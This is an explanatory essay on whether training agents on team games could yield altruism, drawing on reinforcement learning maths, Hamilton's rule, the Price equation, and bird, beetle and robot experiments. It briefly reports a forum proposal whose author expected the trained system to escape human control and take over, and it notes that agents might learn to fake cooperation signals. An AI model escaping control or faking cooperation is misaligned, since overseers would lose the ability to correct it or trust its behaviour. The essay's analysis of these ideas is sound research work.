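# Altruism and cooperation from team games in multi-agent reinforcement learning

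## The idea, and what would count as altruism

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several artificial agents at once through trial, error and reward. The agents share an environment, usually a game or simulation, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Researchers have used the method to build strong players of team video games such as Dota 2 and to study how cooperation arises among agents whose interests conflict.

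Some people hope that training agents on team games could also produce altruism. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, yet it has produced animals that give up a great deal for one another. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal to defend the hive usually dies, and people sometimes risk their lives for strangers. Those who hope for this argue that if altruism evolved without anyone planning it, someone who designs a training environment to produce it should do at least as well.

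In June 2022, a commenter proposed a version of this idea in a thread for basic questions about the safety of artificial general intelligence on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. The commenter wanted to train a pool of agents with different goals and levels of intelligence to cooperate with their equals and show compassion to weaker agents. The agents would learn by self-play, playing against each other and older versions of themselves, as DeepMind's agents for the strategy game StarCraft did. But in StarCraft one side wins what the other loses, so the commenter wanted games that rewarded cooperation by letting an agent do better when it worked with others. To encourage compassion more directly, the commenter suggested adding a term to each agent's reward for how well other agents did, including those with different goals.

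The commenter granted that training on a reward does not reliably give an agent that reward as its goal. Humans evolved under selection for reproduction, and few of them try to have as many children as possible. But they did acquire simpler aims that helped them reproduce, such as avoiding hunger and near-term death. Similarly, an agent in the proposed environment would lose a lot of reward in every game if it killed the other agents or locked them up, so it should learn early and firmly not to. Humans also care a little about other creatures, although their ancestral environment offered little direct incentive for it. The commenter expected agents with a large and direct incentive to become more compassionate than humans. A second commenter had objections to the plan but agreed that such an environment would be much better than the ancestral one for learning altruism.

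The second commenter also asked what "altruistic" meant here. The answer matters because trained agents can easily meet some definitions of altruism but can hardly ever meet others. The difference comes from what reward does to an agent.

### How reward changes an agent

An agent in reinforcement learning follows a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and it normally gives each possible action a probability. When an enemy approaches, for example, the agent might step forward 30% of the time and retreat 70% of the time. An episode is one complete run of the game, such as a battle from the first move to the last. During an episode, the environment issues rewards, which are numbers the designer has attached to events in the game, such as one point for a kill or two points for being alive at the end.

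Training aims to raise the return, the total reward that an agent collects in an episode. Most systems discount later rewards. If r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, give the agent's objective as the expected value of this sum.

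The discount factor γ matters for any behaviour that lowers reward now and raises it later. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an action loses 1 point immediately but brings in 3 points afterwards. At the moment of decision, those 3 points are worth about 1.05 if they arrive ten steps later, which makes the action a slight gain, but only about 0.94 if they arrive eleven steps later, which makes it a loss. Whether an act is a sacrifice can therefore depend on a setting that the designer may have chosen for unrelated reasons. Judging whether an act is a sacrifice requires counting the whole return, because the reward at a single moment can be misleading.

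One family of training methods, called policy gradient methods, changes the policy directly. The agent plays many episodes, and the training program records which actions it took and what return followed. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s,a) ∇ log π_θ(a|s) ]

Here J is the expected return, π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking that action in that situation. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction that makes the action more probable, and Q scales the size of the step. Over many episodes, actions with better returns than the alternatives become more probable. In another family of methods, which includes Q-learning, the agent estimates Q from experience and picks the action with the highest estimate.

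In both cases, the program computes the reward and uses it to alter the agent, which doesn't need to know what reward is or want it. Agents could therefore end up caring about something other than their own score, as the 2022 commenter hoped, but we can't infer from this what they would care about.

When several agents learn at once, each agent's improvement changes the situation the others face, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. An action that is worthless early in training may become excellent later because a team-mate has learned to take advantage of it.

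### Common payoffs, rival teams and mixed motives

How much altruism is possible in a game depends on how the agents' rewards are related, and Du and colleagues classify multi-agent problems by this relationship.

In a common-payoff game, every agent receives the same reward (R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N). The agents' interests don't conflict, but learning can still be hard because it's unclear from the shared reward alone whose action produced it. Working that out is the credit assignment problem. Du and colleagues also describe a looser version in which each agent has its own, possibly private, reward function and the goal is to raise the average reward across all agents.

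Purely competitive games are the opposite case. When two players' rewards always sum to zero, helping the opponent lowers a player's own reward by exactly as much as it raises the opponent's.

Team-against-team games, such as Dota 2 and capture-the-flag, combine cooperation and competition. AI researchers have used both games. Team-mates win or lose together, and what one team wins the other loses, so agents have reason to help only their own team. An agent that shields a team-mate is also helping to beat the other team, so good behaviour within the team is weak evidence of how the agent would treat an outsider. The 2022 commenter had asked for more than help within a team. They wanted compassion towards weaker agents with different goals.

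In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. Du and colleagues also count team-against-team games as mixed-motive, because these games contain both cooperation and competition. Suppose several agents fish in the same lake. Each earns more by taking more fish, whatever the others do, but if all of them take more, the stock collapses and they all earn less than if they had held back. In a social dilemma like this one, each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. An agent that holds back lowers its own reward for the sake of the others, and ordinary training will tend to remove this behavior unless something else in the game makes up for the lost reward.

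### A battle with numbers

The example that runs through this subject is tanking: drawing enemy attacks onto oneself so that team-mates survive or win. The term comes from video games, where a "tank" is a sturdy character whose job is to take the blows. (In sport the same word means losing on purpose, often to get first choice of new players next season. That sense plays no part here.)

Suppose two agents, a guard and an archer, face three enemies in an open field. The enemies attack whichever opponent is nearest. The archer can shoot all three if it has enough time, but it dies quickly once they reach it. If the guard hangs back, the enemies run at the archer, which shoots one of them and dies, and the guard gets away while they are busy. If the guard steps forward and draws their attack, the enemies surround it and eventually kill it, while the archer shoots all three and survives.

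Each agent earns 1 point for every enemy it kills and 2 points for being alive at the end. The points it earns by its own results are its individual reward. The designer can train each agent on its individual reward or on a simple form of shared reward, in which each agent gets half of the team's total points.

| Guard's choice | Guard's individual reward | Archer's individual reward | Team total | Shared reward for each agent |
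|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang back | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Tank | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

By tanking, the guard gives up 2 points of individual reward and the archer gains 4. Measured by individual reward, the guard has made a real sacrifice. But if the designer trains both agents on the shared reward, tanking raises the guard's reward from 1.5 to 2.5, so tanking is the guard's most rewarding choice. The guard acts the same way in both cases, and whether its act counts as a sacrifice depends on which reward is used.

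Individual and shared reward also train the guard in opposite directions. Suppose the guard tanks with probability one half, a single parameter controls this probability through a logistic curve, and the archer's behaviour stays fixed. The policy gradient is then one quarter of the difference in reward between tanking and hanging back. Under individual reward it is ¼ × (0 − 2) = −0.5, so training makes tanking less common. Under shared reward it is ¼ × (2.5 − 1.5) = +0.25, so training makes tanking more common.

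### What the guard gave up, and why

When people say a trained agent behaved altruistically, they may mean one of three things, and evidence for one can fail to support another.

The individual-reward test checks the weakest claim, that the agent lowered its individual reward and raised another agent's. The guard that tanks meets this test under either training scheme, since it ends the battle with no points of its own. The test is useful because an observer who knows the scoring rules can apply it to behaviour alone. However, a designer can get agents to meet it simply by rewarding them for their team-mates' points.

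A stricter test, the training-reward test, is whether the agent lowered the reward it was training on and raised another agent's. Under shared reward, the guard fails this test because tanking earned it a point. No agent in a common-payoff game can pass by helping a team-mate, because both receive the same reward. If the agents share only part of their reward, the result depends on the size of the share.

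An agent that meets the training-reward test is acting against the reward that its training increases. This does happen, but each case needs an explanation. Training may have stopped before it removed the behaviour, or the agent may have learned the behaviour in a setting where it increased its reward and kept it in one where it does not. For example, a guard trained for a long time under shared reward might go on tanking for a while after the designer switches to individual reward. The first thing to establish about any report of an agent "sacrificing its reward" is therefore which reward is meant.

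The first two claims concern behavioural altruism, meaning action that lowers the actor's payoff and raises another's, whatever the motive. They differ over what counts as the payoff. The third claim concerns motivational altruism, which requires the agent to value another's welfare for its own sake and not as a means to its own reward. This requirement is the motive test.

A payoff table cannot show whether a guard passes the motive test. One guard might have learned to pursue points, and tank because tanking earns more of them. Another might have come to value the archer's survival. A third might have no real aims, and walk towards the nearest enemy because that habit scored well. All three behave the same way in battles like those of training, but they could differ when paired with an archer whose points they do not share. The guard that pursues points would hang back, provided it could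 tell that the points were not shared. The other two would still step forward, but only the guard with the habit would also do so when the archer was in no danger.

The motive test may not apply to every trained agent. A small network that plays one simple game may contain nothing that could be called a value, and for such an agent only the claims about behaviour make sense. The 2022 proposal, though, was about far more capable systems, and it depends on the motive. Its author expected the finished system to escape human control, take over a great deal, and then leave humans a share. An agent that helps only because helping raises its score could not be relied on to do that.

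### Altruism, mutual benefit and reciprocity

To clear up confusion over these terms in evolutionary biology, *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) classifies a social behaviour by its effects on the lifetime fitness (roughly, the number of surviving offspring) of the actor and the recipient. The behaviour is altruistic if the actor loses and the recipient gains, mutually beneficial if both gain, selfish if the actor gains at the recipient's expense, and spiteful if both lose. Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection has favoured because of that benefit, so it includes altruism and some kinds of mutual benefit. These definitions do not depend on motives, so a bacterium can be altruistic.

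The condition about selection is worth keeping for games because it excludes accidental help. An untrained agent that moves at random will sometimes draw the enemy away from a team-mate. The team-mate benefits, but the agent did not learn to move that way because of the benefit, so it would be odd to call the behaviour cooperation.

The word "lifetime" matters most for reciprocity. An animal that shares its food today may receive food from the same partner next week, when it is hungry, and gain more than it gave up. Biologists have long called this "reciprocal altruism". West, Griffin and Gardner think that name is misleading because the helper benefits over its lifetime, and they class the behaviour as mutual benefit. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to count the whole return. If the guard tanks in the first battle of an episode because the archer will then cover its retreat in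 the second, and the guard's own points over the episode go up as a result, then its tanking is not altruistic by this standard.

Some proposals that sound altruistic rely on reciprocity. ozb, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a training environment in which agents would learn to respect less intelligent agents because they want more intelligent ones to respect them. Each agent would train among others of widely different intelligence, so nearly every agent could assume that it would one day meet another much smarter than itself. The environment would reward tit-for-tat (answering help with help and harm with harm), with a bias towards cooperation. Agents would need to "eat" resources that they could secure only by working together, and a group of weaker agents could gang up on a strong one.

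This respect could be valuable, and it may well be easier to train than altruism because it benefits the agent that shows it. But an agent would lose its reason to behave well if it became confident that no smarter agent was coming and that weaker agents could no longer combine against it. The environment that the 2022 commenter described has some of the same features, and its games that reward cooperation would also teach mutual benefit. Only the added term for other agents' rewards goes beyond mutual benefit.

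How shared reward fits the biologists' scheme depends on what one takes as the counterpart of fitness. If that counterpart is training reward, which resembles fitness in that it determines which behaviours spread, then tanking under shared reward is mutual benefit, because both the guard and the archer gain a point. But biologists count the worker honeybee, which raises the queen's offspring and seldom has any of its own, as an altruist, even though natural selection favours its way of life. They count only the actor's own reproduction as its gain or loss, and leave out the benefit to relatives that carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule states how large that benefit must be for selection to favour the sacrifice. In a team game, the counterpart of the actor's own reproduction is individual reward, which measures what the actor itself got. By that measure, the guard is in much the same position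 as the bee, and the individual-reward test is the closest match to the biologists' definition.

This reading seems better for judging the proposal. Requiring trained agents to act against their training reward before calling them altruistic would be unreasonable, since evolution did not produce altruists that way either. But under this reading, the comparison with animals by itself supports only the weakest of the three claims. Bees show that selection can produce help that leaves the helper worse off. Evidence that selection can produce concern for others as an end has to come from humans and perhaps some other animals, whose concern is inconsistent and often limited to their own group.

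### What has to go right

To get from team games to agents that care about others, a designer would have to succeed at each of the following steps.

1. Choose what selection acts on. Training can favour the best individual agents, the best teams, or a single policy that every member of a team uses, and self-sacrifice survives only if whatever training favours gains from it.
2. Set the rewards so that sacrifice pays. In the guard's battle an equal split was enough. With a smaller share, or an archer that shoots badly, it might not be.
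3. Get the agents to discover the behaviour. A guard that never steps forward gives the training program nothing to strengthen, and its first attempts will probably fail, because the archer has not yet learned to use the time that the guard buys.
4. Keep the behaviour going when interests conflict. Few agents outside a designed game share all their rewards, and a helpful agent among selfish ones is easy to exploit.
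5. Show that the behaviour extends beyond the team. This means helping strangers, former opponents and beings unlike the agent itself, in situations where nobody pays for the help.

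## Choosing the level of selection: what carries over from evolution

Training can keep or eliminate a guard that takes damage for its teammates, depending on whether the program selects agents by their own points or teams by their total points. Biologists have argued over the same question about natural selection for more than sixty years, and some of their answers are precise enough for a designer to use.

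### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how a gene can spread by making its carriers help others at their own expense. It spreads if enough of the help goes to other carriers, which happens when

rb > c

Here c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, meaning how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry the helper's gene. Relatedness is 1 for a clone, ½ for a child or full sibling, ⅛ for a first cousin and 0 for a random member of the population.

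J. B. S. Haldane, another biologist, had earlier imagined a rare gene that makes people jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning themselves. Here b is one life and c is a tenth of a life. If the child is the rescuer's own, rescues save an average of five copies of the gene for every copy lost. The figure is two and a half for a grandchild or a niece. The gain is slight for a first cousin, and for a first cousin's child, where r is 1/16, rescues lose more copies than they save.

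Relatedness in Hamilton's rule is a statistical quantity, and family ties are only one way to raise it. It is above zero whenever carriers of the gene meet each other more often than they would by chance. The rule can therefore apply to artificial agents, which have no parents.

Biologists can seldom test the rule with exact numbers, because they cannot measure b and c in most animals. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided this problem by evolving simulated robots, for which they could set both values. Groups of eight small robots foraged for eight food items in an arena 50 centimetres square, and a robot scored by pushing an item to the white wall. Each robot had a neural network with 33 connection weights, each set by one gene. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels. The third determined whether the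 robot kept the reward for a delivered item, gaining c, or got nothing while the other seven split a reward of b.

Each population held 1,600 robots in 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its own score, which included what others had shared with it. The researchers set relatedness by varying the number of clones in each group. Eight clones gave r = 1, seven clones and one outsider gave about 0.75, and eight robots drawn at random gave 0. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations.

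The robots started with random genes and shared about half of their items. Over the generations, sharing rose to nearly 100% when r was greater than c/b and fell to nearly zero when r was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing made no difference on average to how well a robot's genes spread, and the populations drifted to widely different levels of sharing.

The rule worked even though the robots broke several of the assumptions behind it. Hamilton's original derivation assumed that genes have small effects and act independently. But when Waibel and colleagues mutated single genes, over 40% of the mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and in nearly 60% of cases a mutation's effect depended on the robot's variant of another gene. However, the researchers had made the task easy in one respect, because evolution only had to choose between two options, altruism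 or no altruism.

The same researchers had also run an experiment in which robots had to physically perform altruistic acts. According to *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, ten robots could each push small tokens, which gave a point only to the robot that pushed them, or work together to push large tokens, which gave a point to every robot in the group. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots evolved to push the large ones even though this lowered their own fitness. Both results concern only behavioural altruism, since networks this small are unlikely to contain a motive.

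### Selection between teams and within them

Hamilton's rule follows the gene. One can also follow the teams, using an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s. For a population divided into teams, and offspring that are of the same type as their parent, it says

w̄Δp = Cov(W, P) + E[Cov(w, z)]

For each individual, z is 1 for an altruist and 0 otherwise, and w is fitness, counted here as number of offspring. For each team, P is the share of altruists and W is the members' average fitness. For the whole population, p is the share of altruists, Δp is its change from one generation to the next, and w̄ is average fitness. Cov is covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. E is the average over teams, with larger teams counting for more.

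Cov(W, P) measures selection between teams and is positive if teams with more altruists do better. E[Cov(w, z)] measures selection within teams and is negative if altruists do worse than their own team-mates. Altruism spreads only if the gain between teams is larger than the loss within them.

Suppose there are two teams of ten, Team A with 8 altruists and Team B with 2. Each member's fitness is 1 plus 5 times the team's share of altruists, minus 1 if the member is an altruist.

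| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring of each altruist | 4 | 1 | |
| Offspring of each other member | 5 | 2 | |
| Altruists in the next generation | 32 of 42 (76%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The altruists' share of each team falls, but their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 57% because the team with most of them grows much faster.

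The equation gives the same answer. The team with more altruists has a share 0.3 above the average and a fitness of 4.2, which is 1.2 above the average of 3. The other team, with a fitness of 1.8, is below both averages by the same amounts, so the covariance between teams is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. Within each team, altruists have one fewer offspring than the others, which gives a covariance of −0.16. The sum is 0.20, and dividing it by the average fitness of 3 gives a rise of about 0.07 in the share of altruists.

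If each team instead has 5 altruists, every altruist has 2.5 offspring and everyone else has 3.5. The teams do equally well, so there is no selection between them, and selection within them cuts the altruists' share from 50% to 42%. The altruists are as generous as before and their generosity has the same effects, so the difference comes only from how the designer sorted them into teams.

Sorting them once is not enough to sustain altruism. If Team A and Team B keep growing separately under the same rule, the altruists' share of the whole population rises for three generations, to about 64%, and then falls, dropping below half in the sixth. By then almost everyone belongs to Team A, where the altruists' share has been falling from the start. Altruism lasts only if something keeps bringing altruists together in new teams.

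### The dispute over group selection

Many biologists doubt that selection between groups has done much in nature, because it seems slow and weak compared with selection within groups. Individuals are born and die faster than groups do, so selfish variants have many generations to spread inside a group before another group replaces it. Migration also makes groups more alike, which leaves fewer differences for selection between groups to act on. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, list the conditions under which it works best: groups are small, their members are closely related, migrants are rare, and failed groups die out completely. They write that most biologists consider this combination so rare that group selection is an improbable explanation of cooperation.

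A common reply is that kin selection and group selection are often two ways of describing the same process. The two teams illustrate this. Each altruist adds 0.5 to the fitness of everyone on its team, including itself, and loses 1, so its net loss c is 0.5 and its nine team-mates gain a total b of 4.5. Averaged over both teams, 64% of an altruist's team-mates are altruists, compared with 36% of a selfish member's. The difference, 0.29, is the relatedness r. Since rb is 1.3, well above c, Hamilton's rule predicts that altruism will spread, as it does. With 5 altruists in each team, an altruist has 4 altruists among its nine team-mates and a selfish member has 5, so r is negative and altruism declines. Both methods give the same size and direction of change.

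Some biologists still disagree about which account better describes the causes, but a designer doesn't need to settle this, since both accounts imply that altruists should be grouped together. The objections drawn from nature are also weaker in a training program, where the designer controls how long teams last, who joins them and what happens to the ones that fail.

### Beetles, hens and quail

Breeders and laboratory biologists have had the same control, and their experiments are a better guide to what selection on groups can do. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) selected whole populations of flour beetles every 37 days, some for many adults and others for few. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a 2014 review, reports that this worked in both directions even though the groups were formed at random, and that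 selecting individual beetles did not work.

The beetles selected for small populations ate one another's young instead of holding back from breeding. Group selection was once supposed to explain how animals avoid exhausting their food supply, because groups whose members bred less would outlast the others. In the LessWrong discussion *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a response to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's use of the beetle example, one commenter argued that the cannibalism supports group selection, since all that matters is that numbers stay low enough not to crash the prey population. Someone replied that the original theory was about genes that harm the individual and benefit the group. Both are right about the beetles. Selecting groups did change them, but the experimenter had selected for a number of adults, and cannibalism achieved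 that number without any sacrifice by the cannibal. A designer who selects teams by their scores likewise risks getting agents that raise the score without sacrificing anything for their teammates.

Group selection worked out much better for hens, which often peck one another to death in shared cages. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment begun in 1982 in which each cage held the offspring of one father, and the breeder kept or rejected each family as a whole. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%). Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

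By contrast, Muir and colleagues recount that selecting the best individual hens from the same base population reduced survival, and that the selected line pecked more feathers and laid fewer eggs. A hen can benefit from harming its cage-mates, and selecting individuals spreads that behaviour. Selection by cage also worked surprisingly fast. The hens' realised heritability, a measure of the response to selection, was initially greater than 1, which is the maximum for an ordinary trait. This is possible because a hen's survival depends on its cage-mates' genes as well as its own, and selecting a cage selects all of them.

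The caged hens were half-sisters, so the experiment combined selection by group with relatedness. Muir and colleagues later varied the composition of groups in an experiment with Japanese quail, which also fight and sometimes eat each other. They bred for weight at 43 days, counting a dead bird's weight as zero, and kept 16 birds to a cage. In one line the cage-mates were half-siblings, and in the other no two had the same father. They estimated each bird's breeding value the same way in both lines. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones.

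Relatedness explains only part of this tenfold difference. The method used the records of a bird's relatives, so when those relatives shared its cage, the estimate also reflected the group's performance. In the mixed cages, group performance had no weight. Muir and colleagues calculated that giving it 20% of the weight in selection would come close to the best possible result, whether or not the cage-mates were related.

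Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a sympathetic history of the subject, reports that the biologist Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments and found that selection between groups had been effective in every one. The experiments are strong evidence that group selection works when an experimenter does the selecting, but weaker evidence about altruism, because the hens and quail mainly evolved to stop hurting each other. A designer of AI systems would be glad to get that result, but a hen gives up less by not pecking its neighbour than a guard does by dying for an archer.

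### From genes to parameters

To apply these results to trained agents, one has to decide what corresponds to what.

| In evolution | In trained agents | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Parameter of the policy network | Training can adjust every parameter a little after each batch of experience |
| Fitness | Return | The designer decides what counts towards the return |
| Death | Losing or dying in an episode | The policy survives and plays the next episode |
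| Relatedness | Agents sharing parameters or behaving alike | Separately trained networks have no matching genes to compare |
| Group | Team | The designer chooses its members |

In nature, a gene spreads because its carriers leave more offspring. An agent that learns by policy gradient needs no rivals or offspring, because the program only compares different actions by the same policy. Selection between policies occurs only if the designer trains a population and has the program replace the others with copies of the successful members. Even then, a copied policy usually keeps what it has learned, whereas an animal inherits its parents' genes but not their experience.

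Evolution and team games differ most in what death means for the individual. A bee that dies defending the hive can leave no offspring afterwards, and that entire loss counts against the gene for stinging. A guard that dies absorbing damage for its team loses 2 points, then starts the next battle with its policy intact and can even learn from having died. Its death would be equivalent to the bee's only if the program deleted its policy and copied another in its place. An agent therefore loses much less by sacrificing itself in a game than an animal does in nature. This makes self-sacrifice easier to train but weaker evidence of altruism, because an agent that has learned to lose an episode for a team-mate may not have learned to accept being shut down for one.

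Relatedness is also harder to define for learned networks. The robots in the experiment by Waibel and colleagues had the same 33 genes in the same places, so one could compare any two robots gene by gene. But two networks that learned separately may behave identically with completely different parameters, so it makes more sense to define their relatedness by behaviour, as how much more likely an agent's partner is to help if the agent itself helps. Waibel and colleagues note that some versions of Hamilton's rule already use the partner's behaviour this way.

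### One policy for every agent

Many programs train a single network and use it for every member of the team. Since team-mates with the same parameters are clones, this looks like a relatedness of 1, at which Hamilton's rule favours any sacrifice that benefits others more than it harms the one making it. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, populations of 100 simulated robots evolved for 500 generations. Robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help them often, as the rule predicts. Robots paired with random partners helped less than they would have by accident, because they evolved to keep out of each other's way.

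But a shared network does not produce this result by itself. When evolution tests a genome carried by clones, the genome's success is their combined success. A common way of training a shared network computes a policy gradient for each agent from that agent's own return, then sums these gradients. If the agents earn individual rewards, the guard's step forward gets no credit in this sum for the archer's extra points.

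Sharing parameters acts like relatedness only when the program also counts the rewards of every agent that uses them. In the guard's battle, when the guard tanks with probability one half, the update under individual reward was −0.5, and it stays there if the archer runs on the same network. To treat the two as clones, the program would have to score the guard's action by their combined points. The team's total is 5 if the guard tanks and 3 if it hangs back, so the update becomes ¼ × (5 − 3) = +0.5.

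Sharing one network prevents selfish variants from arising inside the team. In a real group of clones, a mutation can produce a cheat that spreads at the others' expense. With a shared network, any change reaches every member at once, so the within-team loss in the Price equation disappears. This protection ends when the agent meets partners with other policies.

Agents that share a network can still act differently. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, suggest adding an identifier for each agent's type to the shared network's input, so that it can learn a different policy for each type. A guard and an archer could then specialise, much as worker and queen bees develop differently from similar genes. But if the program scores each type on its own rewards, the identifier also makes it easier for the network to learn a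 selfish policy for each type.

### Separate learners and competing teams

Independent learners, each with its own network and reward, are the opposite case. The effect of an agent's actions on others influences its update only if their response changes its own later reward. Relatedness is effectively zero, and in a social dilemma these agents usually learn to be selfish.

Another option is to train a population of teams and copy the best, as Muir did with cages of hens. This selects for whatever helps the team, but each comparison between teams gives little information about which agents helped. A guard that hangs back on a team with a very good archer gets copied along with the archer. If the program moves agents between teams, it also has to choose which agents to copy, and choosing those with the highest individual scores reintroduces selection within teams.

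*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) tested several arrangements of this kind in two social dilemmas, each for five players over 1,000 steps. In *Cleanup*, agents earn a point for every apple they collect, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no points. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster where other apples are nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can also pay 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

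Each agent had a policy network that learned by reinforcement during its lifetime, and most setups added a small reward network with two hidden nodes. The reward network took every player's recent points as input and produced an extra reward, which the program added to the agent's own points for training. Only mutation and selection changed the reward network's weights, so evolution could favor agents that were rewarded for others' success if those agents did better in the end.

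The researchers drew agents from a population of 50 and varied how the program grouped them and what it selected. The program grouped agents at random in some runs, and in others it ranked them by how cooperative they had recently been (in Cleanup, by how many steps they had spent cleaning) and grouped those of similar rank.

| Grouping | Reward network | Basis for selecting the reward network | Result |
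|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | | Total reward near 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One for each agent | The agent's own points | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| By cooperativeness | None | | Same as random grouping without a reward network |
| By cooperativeness | One for each agent | The agent's own points | Very high in both games |
| Random | One for the whole group | The group's total points | About as high as grouping by cooperativeness |

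When agents were grouped at random, separate reward networks evolved to be selfish. An agent whose network rewards it for other agents' apples will clean more and eat less than its companions, so a program that copies the agents with the most apples will tend to eliminate it. This matches the two-team example when altruists are spread evenly between the teams.

Grouping agents by cooperativeness fixed the problem because cleaners then shared their apples with other cleaners. Biologists call a trait of this kind a "green beard", after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Grouping worked only if the agents also had reward networks. Without them, learning from apples alone probably removed any tendency to clean, leaving no lasting differences in cooperativeness to sort by. The method also requires a signal that agents cannot fake.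 Here the program counted the cleaning steps itself, but an agent that could raise its rank by pretending to cooperate would probably learn to do so.

A reward network shared by the whole group needs no such signal. In each episode, the program drew policy networks at random for the five players and gave all of them the same reward network, drawn from a separate population. It then judged each policy by its own points and the reward network by the group's total. Because the players shared a reward network, no reward network could gain by exploiting another in the same group, so the within-team term of the Price equation was zero for the reward networks. The results matched those of an earlier hand-designed reward that penalized inequality.

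The results in the table all come from giving the shared reward network the rewards that players had already received. When the network instead took in each player's estimate of its future reward, results were generally worse and less stable, probably because those estimates mean little until the agents have learned to make them.

The best reward networks that evolved in Cleanup simply rewarded agents when others got apples. Those that evolved in Harvest were more complicated, and Wang and colleagues think this complexity may have been needed to stop the agents from overpicking. A designer who chose one formula for caring about others for every game might therefore have picked the wrong one for some of them.

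Agents that clean while others eat pass the individual-reward test in those episodes if reward is measured by their own apples, but they fail the training-reward test because the reward network rewards them for cleaning. On motives, the experiment comes closer than the robots did, since a reward for others' success might teach an agent to value that success. But Wang and colleagues measured apples, fines and how equally the players shared, and these measures cannot distinguish valuing others from seeking reward. They also gave the agents perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, which nobody has outside a simulation. As a next step, they suggest replacing it with a noisier signal, such as a smile or a frown.

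### Writing relatedness into the reward

Rosseau and colleagues take a more direct route. They give every agent a made-up genotype, a short list of numbers, and train it on its own reward plus everyone else's, weighted by how similar their genotypes are. Agent i's inclusive reward is

r*ᵢ = rᵢ + Σ h(gᵢ, gⱼ) rⱼ

where the sum runs over all other agents j, rⱼ is the reward agent j earns for itself, and h(gᵢ, gⱼ) is the share of places at which the two genotypes match. If agent i's genotype is 1111 and agent j's is 1110, then h is ¾. Unrelated agents are indifferent to each other, identical ones share everything, and the rest fall in between.

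The researchers tested this on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. They created 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six genes with two variants each, and had every agent play against all 64, including itself. The agents learned by Q-learning and could recognise their opponents but not see their genotypes. They learned to cooperate when h was greater than c/b, which is Hamilton's rule with h in place of r. When they were trained on their own payoffs instead, they all defected.

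The agreement with biology is built into the reward formula. Cooperating changes an agent's inclusive reward by hb − c, so it increases that reward exactly when hb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. Waibel and colleagues instead let the rule emerge from which robots reproduced. The experiment here does show that simple learners can find the right choice for each of 64 opponents by trial and error.

In a further experiment, agents could not tell their opponents apart and had to treat them all alike. The researchers placed eight communities of eight identical agents on a network and varied the number of connections between communities. The inclusive reward raised cooperation, which rose further when agents mostly met agents identical to themselves and when the benefit of cooperating was large relative to its cost. Some cooperation appeared even without the inclusive reward. Rosseau, Avalos and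 Nowé presented these experiments at a 2022 workshop in *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula*.

The 2025 paper also plans tests in Neural MMO, a game world where agents forage and fight, and would be able to reproduce. Genetic relatedness would allow relationships there that fixed teams can't. If type A shares 60% of its genes with types B and C, while B and C share only 20% with each other, A might cooperate with both while B and C fight each other. Rosseau and colleagues expect food shortages to make agents favour close relatives over distant ones, because food eaten by a distant relative is no longer available to a close one.

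An inclusive reward gives an agent no reason to help anyone whose genotype has nothing in common with its own. This is a drawback for the 2022 proposal, which was meant to produce compassion between agents with different goals. The designer could give strangers a high h, but that would be the designer's decision about whom agents should care for, and it could not be justified by appeal to evolution.

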